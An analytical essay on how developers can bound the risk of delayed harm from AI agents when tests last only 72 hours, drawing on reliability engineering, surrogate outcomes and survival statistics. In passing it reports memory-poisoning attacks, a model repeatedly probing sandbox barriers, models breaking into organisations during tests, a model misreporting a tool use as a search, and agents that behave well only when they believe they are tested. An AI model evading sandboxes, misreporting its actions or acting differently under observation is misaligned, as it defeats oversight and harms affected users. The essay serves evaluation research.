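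Attackers can exploit memory too. *PerMIT* (2026) describes an attack called Trojan Hippo, which plants instructions in an agent's memory through a single untrusted tool call and activates them only in a later session. A 72-hour test that includes the tool call but not the activation would record no harm.

Clearing an agent's memory may not be enough if the agent can also change files or accounts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes itself a note on how to run a routine check, then follows the note in a later session and exposes login credentials. To test a restart, engineers can list everything the agent can change and compare it with the original state. They can also give the same requests to a restarted agent and a new one, but this is a weak check for rare harm, because even forty requests without a violation leave a 95% upper limit of 7.2% on the violation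 rate.

Small effects carried over from one session to the next can add up. If each session's cumulative hazard were 20% higher than the previous session's, the limit on the 30-day risk would rise from 2.95% to 7.5%.

Even a perfect restart doesn't reset the agent's surroundings. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent without memory on 1,867 messages from an employee of Enron, the American energy company, covering 20 months as the company approached collapse. Such an agent effectively restarts before every message, yet its cumulative count of violations kept rising. The researchers attribute this to the emails becoming more numerous and more sensitive. But a cumulative count can never fall, so its rise is evidence of a growing hazard only if the count rises faster over time.

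Restarts also do nothing about damage that is already under way, such as faulty code from the first session that an attacker exploits in week three. The 2.95% limit does not cover such harm because the test followed each run only to hour 72.

### Speeding up the test

Engineers have long faced the same problem with parts that must last for years, so they run the parts under harsher conditions and convert the result with an acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one test hour represents. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, describe a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the factor is 112/8 = 14, and the median life falls to 12/14 of a year, or about 10 months.

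This conversion assumes that the number of loads a bearing survives doesn't depend on how quickly the loads follow one another. The assumption fails for a toaster that has no time to cool between uses. Some parts of copying machines last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test would make them look more durable than they are.

Heat is another common way to speed up ageing. Escobar and Meeker describe an electrical component designed for use at 50 °C, which engineers plan to test at 120 °C. How much faster the component ages at 120 °C depends on the activation energy, which determines how strongly heat speeds up the chemical reaction behind the failure. Across the plausible range of this energy, the component ages between 12.9 and 46.4 times faster, so a 1,000-hour test could represent from 1.5 to 5.3 years of normal use.

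The developer of the AI agent needs an acceleration factor of 10 for a 72-hour test to represent 720 hours. Escobar and Meeker cite the engineer R. A. Evans, who considered factors of 10 reasonable and much larger ones mostly imaginary. He was writing about physical products, where engineers usually know which process they are speeding up. For an AI agent, a tester could try to speed up the clock, the rate of events or the growth of memory.

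*SCLATE* (2026) describes a test system with a simulated clock that runs at normal speed while the agent works and skips the time when it is only waiting. An agent that works a tenth of the time could complete a simulated 30-day deployment in 72 hours, but one that works continuously would still need the full 30 days.

In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simulated clock to run agents through weeks of recorded news, market prices and social media posts. Some agents were idle for whole simulated days. Repeated runs of the same model with the same settings also differed widely, partly because in some runs the agent forgot its instructions or used up its budget before the end. The study measured task performance rather than harm, but it shows that testers can observe behaviour over weeks of simulated time without waiting that long.

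If 1,000 runs reached simulated hour 720 without harm, the 95% upper limit on the probability of harm within 30 simulated days would be 0.30%, however the hazard varied over that time. The developer would still have to show that a simulated month resembles a real one. In ReLiveGym, the recorded world doesn't react to the agent, so a reckless trade can't move the market and an offended customer can't complain. A simulated clock would expose the expiring credentials only if the sandbox's login service also followed that clock.

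Testers can also make events more frequent, for example by sending an agent 200 emails a day instead of 20. If the chance of harm per email stays the same, the factor is 10. But a crowded inbox might cause mistakes that never happen in normal use, or push an early malicious email out of the agent's memory before it can do damage. For cases where the rate matters, Escobar and Meeker give the factor as the ratio of the two rates raised to a power p. If p is 0.5 instead of 1, ten times as many emails give a factor of only 3.2, and the 72-hour test represents 228 hours instead of 720. Testers need to observe failures at two or more rates to estimate p.

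The third option is to start the agent with a memory that already contains weeks of work. Suppose the tester has realistic copies of an agent's complete state at days 0, 3, 6 and so on up to day 27, and starts 100 runs of 72 hours from each. Together the ten groups cover a whole 30-day deployment. If S is the chance that a deployment lasts 30 days without harm, the chance that all 1,000 runs are clean is S^100. If they are all clean, the 95% upper limit on the 30-day risk is 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%, even if the hazard rises with the agent's age.

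Realistic copies are hard to get. Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of the stored material and found that violations mostly still rose with its amount, so an artificial history may be a fair substitute for a real one. But for one memory system, complete shuffling substantially reduced the effect. An artificial history may also lack the mistakes that this agent would have made and stored. The best check is to let some agents run for 30 days and compare them with agents that started from artificial copies.

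### Why the acceleration factor needs long runs

Engineers can sometimes estimate a factor without seeing any failures in normal use. In one data set that Escobar and Meeker discuss, none of 30 electronic devices failed at the normal temperature of 10 °C, but 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. Engineers can use the Arrhenius relationship, a formula from chemistry, to connect these results and extrapolate down to 10 °C.

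No comparable law connects an agent's workload to its hazard, so the developer has to estimate the acceleration factor by comparing accelerated runs with normal-speed runs that last long enough for late harms to appear. If neither kind of run produces harm, the data are compatible with every possible factor. The developer could estimate the factor from an older, riskier agent, but would have to assume that the same factor applies to the new one.

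The accelerated test must also produce the same kind of failure as normal use. In a test of light-emitting diodes, the highest combination of heat and current caused a new kind of failure. When engineers included those data, they got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in normal use.

A harsh test can still help find weaknesses. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* distinguishes this widely accepted use from attempts to demonstrate reliability, which assume that engineers have identified one dominant cause of failure and know how to speed it up. Red-team tests, in which people try to make an AI system misbehave, resemble the first use. They can reveal a problem to fix, but an hour of attacks has no known equivalent in hours of ordinary deployment.

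### Early signs of late harm

Doctors often can't wait years to learn whether a treatment prolongs life, so they measure a surrogate outcome, something that changes sooner, such as tumour size. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome. They learn the prediction from a dataset with both early and late outcomes, then apply it to a newer experiment with only the early ones.

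An AI developer could use attempts to get around a blocked permission as an early sign of later harm. Suppose 20% of an older model's deployments with such an attempt in the first 72 hours caused harm by day 30, compared with 0.5% of the rest. If 10% of the older deployments had an attempt, their overall risk was 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 2.45%. If the new model makes an attempt in 2% of its runs, its predicted risk is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.89%.

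The calculation estimates the effect of switching models correctly under three assumptions:

- The comparison of early signs is fair, for example because the developer assigned tasks to the two models at random.
- Among runs with the same early signs and the same task description, the choice of model makes no further difference to late harm. Athey and colleagues call this surrogacy.
- The link between early signs and late harm is the same in the old data and the new experiment, which they call comparability.

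Surrogacy fails if the new model can cause late harm without showing the early sign. Suppose the developer trained the model not to test permission barriers, and the training removed the visible attempts but not the behaviour that used to lead to harm. The predicted risk would be 0.89%, but the actual risk could still be 2.45%.

A heart drug trial shows how serious the error can be. People with irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that drugs that suppress these beats would save lives. The trial took only patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 7.7% of the patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo, according to *Preliminary report* (1989). The drugs suppressed the warning sign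 but increased the risk of death.

Nobody can test surrogacy with early data alone. Athey and colleagues checked it using a Californian job-training programme with nine years of records. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its first six quarters and the records of three other sites. The prediction was close to the actual long-term effect, but the early measures included employment, which was also the late outcome. A rare harm has no such early version, because a run either has caused the harm or hasn't.

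Online platforms have more experience than any AI developer in predicting long-term effects from short-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, mostly from large platforms, who considered it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

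Early effects can reverse. When Facebook removed some quality controls from its ranking of posts for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. The experts generally agreed that a prediction works only for the kind of experiment that produced it, and that checking it requires at least some long experiments. They also expected simple early measures to work poorly for rare, one-time events and for radical changes to a product. Both conditions apply to a new AI agent that might cause a serious harm.

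Existing long experiments may be a biased sample. Platforms usually stop an experiment early if its effects are very bad, so they have little data on what would have followed. Similarly, a developer who shuts down every agent that tries to get around a barrier won't learn how often such attempts lead to harm.

A lack of early signs is also hard to interpret. If none of the 1,000 test runs contained an attempt, the predicted risk would be 0.5%, the rate of harm among older deployments that had no attempt. Even to support 0.5% as a 95% upper limit, about 600 such deployments would all have to stay free of harm for 30 days. Akkil and colleagues found that their simulated towns diverged within a week, which is encouraging, but five towns are far too few to estimate the link between early signs and later harm.

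### Records of earlier models

Earlier models may already have run for months, so their records can cover the later hours that a new model's test doesn't reach. Before using these records, the developer must correct for differences between the earlier models' tasks and the new model's. Suppose an older model completed 9,000 coding deployments of 30 days, of which 9 caused harm, and 1,000 web deployments of the same length, of which 20 caused harm. Its overall rate was 29 in 10,000, or 0.29%. If half of the new model's deployments will be web tasks, this rate is misleading because web tasks made up only 10% of the older model's deployments.

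Reweighting corrects for the change in mix by weighting each old deployment by its type's future share divided by its past share. Coding tasks fall from 90% to 50% of the total, so each coding deployment gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Web tasks rise from 10% to 50%, so each web deployment gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted rate is (9 × 0.56 + 20 × 5)/10,000 = 1.05%, more than three times the original rate.

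This is the right rate for the new model if two conditions hold. First, every type of task that the new model will do must appear in the old records, which is the positivity condition. Second, the new model must cause harm at the same rate as the old one on each type of task, which is a form of comparability. Reweighting can't make the second condition true, because it only changes how much each recorded harm counts. If the new model can fail in a way that the old model never did, the records contain no harm of that kind, and its weighted total is zero whatever the weights are.

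For example, OpenAI's paused model kept trying to get past sandbox barriers, but years of records from earlier models would have contained few such attempts.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests how well one model's record predicts the next model's behaviour. It compares two forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave in real use. The simpler forecast is the previous model's rate. For the other, researchers have the unreleased model write the next reply in recent real conversations, then count the misbehaviour in those replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the work covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations, and the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they saw how people used it.

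Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in this comparison, 11 changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate for 8 of those 11, but for only 3 of the other 9. The previous model's rates therefore work well when little has changed, but more than half changed by at least this much, and a developer can't know in advance which ones will.

Unlike old records, the simulation can also reveal new kinds of failure. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) describes one in GPT-5.1, which used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a search. Automated checks of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10.

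But the simulation tests only the next reply in a conversation that an older model has shaped. After 500 hours of its own work, the new model would have different files and memories, and perhaps different habits. To check whether an older model's records can predict late harm in a newer one, a developer would need long records from at least two successive models. Such records may understate harm, because developers withdraw models that behave badly before those models build up a long history.

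### Which causes of delay remain

The table shows how the four arguments apply to the causes of delay.

| Cause of delay | Restarts | Faster tests | Early signs | Earlier models' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors build up in memory or context | Help if they remove everything the agent stored | Help if the stored history is realistic | Help if errors become visible before harm | Help if the new model builds up errors in the same way |
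| The harm is rare | Make no difference | Help if more events mean proportionally more chances of harm | Help if near misses are more common than harm | Help if the rate is the same |
| An action does damage later | Don't help | Help if the simulation includes the later consequences | Help if inspectors can recognise the faulty work | Help if older models took the same kinds of action |
| An outside event triggers the harm | Don't help | Help if testers know which event to include | Rarely help | Help if the event has happened before |
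| Users or other agents change | Don't help | Don't help with real people | Help if the change starts early | Help if the new model affects them in the same way |

Month-end closing is an outside event that testers can simulate and find in old records. But restarts don't prevent a new type of attack that appears in the third week, testers can't simulate it before anyone has invented it, the first 72 hours contain no sign of it, and the old records end before it. The arguments also do little to rule out gradual effects on users that no earlier model has had. People can't form a month-long attachment to a chatbot in three days, and a survey on day three can find only effects that have already begun.

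These methods can also miss new kinds of faulty work. If a new model writes code with a flaw that inspectors don't recognise, the flaw passes the early check, remains after every restart and has no precedent in the records. A simulation would expose it only if the simulated attackers happened to find it.

All four arguments could fail for an agent that behaves well only while it believes it is being tested. Its deployed sessions would differ from the test runs within the first hour, so the 0.30% limit would not apply even to one session. More realistic tests reduce this problem. Simulated deployments looked much closer to real use than traditional evaluations did on OpenAI's measures of whether a model notices it is being tested. But that result comes from replaying conversations, and an agent that works in a sandbox for a month has many more opportunities to notice that its surroundings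 are artificial.

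## What does longer observation give, and when can a forecast of delayed harm be checked?

If a new model causes a new kind of harm in its third week, the only sure way to see it is to watch the model for three weeks. The developer could have done this with the same 72,000 hours by running the agent 100 times for 720 hours each. The table compares that design with the original one and with a mixture, for the case where no run causes harm and without any assumptions about the hazard.

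| Design (72,000 hours each) | 95% limit on harm within 3 days | 95% limit on harm within 30 days | Shortest possible duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of 72 hours | 0.30% | None | 3 days |
| 500 runs of 72 hours and 50 of 720 hours | 0.54% | 5.8% | 30 days |
| 100 runs of 720 hours | 2.95% | 2.95% | 30 days |

Whether the short or long runs are more likely to reveal a problem depends on when the harm occurs. If 0.2% of runs cause harm in the first three days and none do later, the 1,000 short runs have an 86% chance of showing at least one case, and the 100 long runs have an 18% chance. If 2% of runs cause harm between days 3 and 30 and none do earlier, the long runs have an 87% chance and the short runs have no chance.

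### Risks too low to test

A limit of 2.95% is still high for a widely used agent. If customers start a million 30-day deployments, the developer can expect fewer than one harm only if the risk per deployment is below one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million 30-day runs without harm. Completing those runs in 10,000 parallel sandboxes would take about 25 years.

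Aviation engineers have faced this problem too. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At a constant failure rate, such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years on average for the first failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

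Butler and Finelli add that the task is even harder if the failure rate changes during a flight. Engineers would then have to put the system into the state it would have at each point of the flight and test it there. The equivalent for an AI tester would be to start runs from copies of an agent's later memory.

Testing a system faster than it runs in normal use can shorten the wait for a failure in some cases. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure is 1.3 years of testing. For a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second, it is more than a million years. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody must also check whether each answer was right.

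Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from prior beliefs. They assume a constant failure rate and an observer who knows nothing about it beforehand. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer should give the system a t₀/(t₀ + t) probability of lasting another t hours. After the 72,000 harm-free hours, the chance of another 720 without harm is 99%, but the chance of another 72,000 is 50%. Likewise, testing would have to run for a billion hours without harm to give a 50% chance of a billion more.

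An observer with a favourable prior belief can claim more, but most of the claim then comes from that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is an even chance of lasting a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand hours. To reach that goal, the observer must be almost fully convinced before the test starts that the system has that chance.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to show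 that way.

Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but they think the doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit. The lowest rate a test can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

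### Claims that stop where the test stopped

A developer can avoid extrapolating by stating the period that each risk estimate covers. The 1,000 runs support the claim "At most 0.30% of runs cause harm within 72 hours, with 95% confidence" if deployment resembles the test. "No harm in 72,000 hours of testing" is also true, but a reader could easily take it as evidence about a 30-day deployment.

The developer can also end every run at hour 72 so that the deployment fits the claim. Customers then can't run tasks that take longer. If they start a new run with the old one's files and memory, the cap does little, for the same reasons that an incomplete restart does little.

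### Staged release

The developer can raise a cap as evidence comes in. Suppose it limits ordinary deployments to 72 hours but lets 100 closely watched ones, chosen at random, run for up to 30 days. When this group reaches day 10 without harm, the developer raises the cap for the rest to 10 days, and it continues this way up to 30 days. At each step, the 95% upper limit on the risk of harm up to the new cap is 2.95%.

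Repeated looks at the data don't inflate the chance of a false claim here, as they often do elsewhere. The developer can make a false claim only if all 100 deployments pass, without harm, the age at which the true risk first exceeds 2.95%, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The method requires people to notice harm promptly. If discovery takes two days, the cap has to stay two days behind the leading group.

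The early users bear the untested risk. If the login credentials of all 100 agents in the leading group expire at hour 73, all 100 cause harm. The developer could start with ten deployments and add the other 90 only after those finish. This would protect 90 users but take a month longer. Ten deployments are also too few to reveal most smaller problems, since a 3% risk has only a 26% chance of showing up among them.

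Choosing the group is also difficult. Staff and volunteers can agree to the risk, but they may use the agent more carefully than the public will, so their record may not apply to everyone else. A random sample avoids that bias but exposes people who didn't volunteer. Users also can't consent on behalf of outsiders, such as the organisations that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests.

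Littlewood and Strigini had suggested that some systems could face looser requirements when they first enter operation. In their 2011 article, they describe this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and say that technical evidence should not be overstated to settle it. For an AI agent, that decision would include how many people may be exposed, how quickly the developer can stop every copy, and who pays for the damage.

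### Models that change before the follow-up ends

Staged release also takes up part of a model's useful life. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and its successor in February 2026. If a model is replaced after 90 days, a 30-day leading group takes up a third of that time, and a 90-day follow-up would finish just as the replacement arrived.

Following up the old model still has some value after that, although follow-up of the new model starts from zero. Code the old model wrote may remain in use for years, and its record can support forecasts for later models if they behave similarly.

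Even a small repair can cause this problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A developer who updates an agent every two weeks will therefore never have a 30-day record of the version in use, however long the product has been on the market.

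### Monitoring after release

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, they must also have a written monitoring plan and, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for the plan.

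In June 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Whether the developer's agent counts as high-risk depends on what people use it for.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 55*. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

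These duties can lengthen the follow-up, because harms that appear in month three enter the record. But Article 72 sets no minimum length for a test before release, and it requires monitoring only in proportion to the risk. Incident reports alone can't give a rate of harm, because the provider also needs to know how many deployments were running, for how long, and which ones nobody was monitoring.

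OpenAI, which paused and later restored access to its long-running model, goes further in now holding that an evaluation should match real deployments in the length of its runs as well as in the kinds of task. To check its new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is OpenAI's own account of its work with one model, and it doesn't commit the company to a particular length of follow-up for the next one.

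A monitor can also change the record by pausing a run just before it would have caused harm. The record then shows a harmless run that ended early, so the data describe the agent together with its monitor and provide little information about the same agent without one.

### Bounds that change during a run

Long records let a developer revise a bound during a deployment. This is useful because a bound set at the start can be less reliable for deployments that have already run a long time without harm. Suppose a risky agent causes harm in 950 of 1,000 runs by hour 72, and 900 of these harms come before hour 60. The forecast "harm by hour 72" is right for 95% of all runs, but for only half of the 100 runs still free of harm at hour 60.

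History-Aware Prediction Sets, a method from Wang and colleagues, is designed to achieve the chosen coverage among these survivors. A model trained on the logs up to a decision time, such as hour 60, gives a series of intervals, each wider than the last. The analyst takes calibration runs that caused harm after hour 60 and finds the narrowest interval in the series that contains the time of harm in 90% of them. The usual weights correct for censoring.

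In simulations with 1,000 cases and a 90% target, coverage stayed close to 90%. Compared with methods that used only the information available at the start, the typical interval was 5% to 23% shorter at the earlier of two decision times and 34% to 75% shorter at the later one. The gain of up to 60% on real patients came from data on 929 people with colon cancer. Among 312 people with a liver disease, the gain was only 9% to 22%.

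The method also handles operators stopping runs that look dangerous better. Wang and colleagues allow censoring to depend on the recorded history, so the method remains valid when operators base these decisions only on the logs, provided that the analyst models the decisions correctly. In the simulations, coverage could fall below its target when the censoring model was wrong.

Because of the positivity condition, operators would still have to let some of the runs that look dangerous continue, preferably in a sandbox.

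### Scoring forecasts up to a fixed time

A developer who has to extrapolate may want to know which forecaster to trust. Suppose two forecasters agree about every hour of the test and put the chance of harm within 72 hours at 0.1%. The first expects the hazard to stay constant afterwards, which gives a 30-day risk of 1%. The second expects the hazard to rise enough to make the 30-day risk 63%.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), so lower is better. For a run without harm at hour 72, both forecasters score 0.001², or 0.000001. They also tie at every earlier hour, so their scores would be equal even after a million 72-hour runs.

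A few long runs would be enough to tell the two forecasters apart. If a deployment reaches day 30 without harm, the first forecaster scores 0.0001 and the second 0.40. The chance that five deployments all reach day 30 without harm is 95% if the first forecaster is right and 0.7% if the second is. Telling closer forecasts apart takes more data. The chance that a hundred deployments all avoid harm is 37% if the risk for each is 1%, and 5% if it is 3%.

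Analysts often average the Brier score over all times up to a fixed horizon. For a fair comparison, the horizon has to lie within the follow-up. Even then, the later outcomes of runs that ended early are unknown. Analysts usually correct for this by giving more weight to the runs that evaluators did observe, assuming that censoring is unrelated to the risk of harm.

Komiyama and Matsuda (2026) drop that assumption in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*. For each censored case, they calculate the best and worst scores that any later event time could produce. Averaging these over all cases gives a range that must contain the true score.

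The range of possible scores can be wide for safety forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives every run a 95% chance of staying harmless through hour 72. Of 1,000 runs, 980 reach hour 72 without harm, and an operator stops the other 20 early. The average score at hour 72 is 0.0025 if those 20 would have stayed harmless and 0.0205, about eight times as high, if all of them would have caused harm. Komiyama and Matsuda show that a censored case widens the range most when the forecast is close to 0% or 100%, as forecasts of rare harm are.

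Their simulations show how the usual remedy can fail. In one setting, 30% of cases were censored before the horizon, and censoring was strongly related to the event. The usual 95% interval contained the true score in 64% of samples with 250 cases, but in only 12% with 1,000 cases, because the interval had narrowed around the same wrong value.

Comparing two models is easier than scoring one, because both are scored against the same unknown event times. When Komiyama and Matsuda compared three survival models on each of three data sets, their ranges for the difference between two models' scores were 8% to 20% as wide as those from combining the models' separate ranges.

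| Data | Horizon | Censored before the horizon | Did the data support the usual ranking without assumptions about censoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until unemployed people found full-time work | 26 weeks | 56.3% | No |
| Time until customers left a music service | 365 days | 22.4% | No |
| Time until borrowers repaid a mortgage early | 60 months | 0.4% | Yes |

Evaluators who want to compare forecasters on an AI test should let nearly every run continue to the horizon, or at least stop runs only for reasons fixed in advance.

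### Forecasts that are settled early

Some forecasts can be checked before the full follow-up ends. Mao notes the first day on which the record is enough to tell whether a forecast of a patient's days at home in the next year was right. In one invented example, a patient dies on day 330 after 270 days at home. A forecast of 100 to 200 days was certain to be wrong on day 230, when the patient's time at home passed 200 days. A forecast of 140 to 340 days was certain to be right on day 170, because the patient had by then spent at least 140 days at home and enough days in hospital to make a total above 340 impossible.

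Using these early decisions makes the calibration more stable. In Mao's simulations with 40% censoring, the intervals for days alive narrowed from an average of 95 days to 64, with coverage still near 90%. When Mao also used a model to estimate how the unsettled cases would end, the average width fell to 46 days, almost the same as with complete data. But coverage dropped to 73% when both that model and the censoring model left out an important risk factor.

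A developer could forecast that an agent will run into between 5 and 20 blocked permissions in 30 days. A 21st block on day 12 would already prove that forecast wrong. A forecast of "no harm within 30 days" can be proved wrong on any day, but it can be confirmed only on day 30. If 3 of 100 deployments have caused harm by day 12 and the other 97 are still running, the only settled forecasts are the 3 wrong ones, so leaving out the unsettled forecasts would give an error rate of 100%. Mao's weights correct for this, provided that enough deployments are followed to the end.

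### Backtesting on older records

A developer with 30-day records from an earlier model can test an extrapolation method before relying on it. The developer hides everything after day 3, makes the forecast, and compares it with what happened by day 30. Researchers did the same with cancer trials, fitting curves to early data and checking them against later survival.

Suppose an earlier model completed 10,000 deployments and 20 of them caused harm in the first three days. A constant hazard implies about 200 harms by day 30. A Weibull curve with a shape parameter k of 0.6, which means the hazard falls over time, implies 20 × 10^0.6, or about 80. If the full records contain 90 harms by day 30, the constant-hazard forecast was far too high and the Weibull forecast was close. This test can't distinguish k = 0.6 from k = 0.7, which implies about 100 harms, because chance could easily have changed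 the 20 early harms to 16 or 24.

The hidden part has to include everything that people learned after day 3. If a harm happened on day 2 but was discovered on day 40, a forecaster working on day 3 would not have known about it, so leaving it in the early data makes the method look better than it is. The analyst should also choose the method before seeing the later records, because trying ten curves and reporting the one that came closest uses those records to pick the curve.

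Ten thousand deployments of one model show how well the method worked for that model, but the developer needs backtests on many models to learn whether the method works for a new one. Suppose there are nine backtested models, and the actual number of harms was at most four times the forecast for each. If the new model were exchangeable with these nine, there would be a 90% chance that its ratio of actual to forecast harms is no higher than the largest ratio among them. A forecast of 0.5% for the new model would then give an upper limit of 2%.

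Littlewood and Strigini get a similar figure for a development method that has succeeded all n times it was used. An observer who knows nothing else should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 10/11 after nine successes. They consider even this optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way. This concern applies especially to AI models, because developers build each one to do things the last one couldn't.

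A developer without old records could backtest within the 72-hour test by hiding everything after hour 7 and forecasting the rest. This is also a tenfold extrapolation, and it uses the right model. But any agent that caused no harm during the test would pass, including the one whose credentials expire at hour 73, because a forecast of no harm by hour 72 would be correct whatever happens on day 4.
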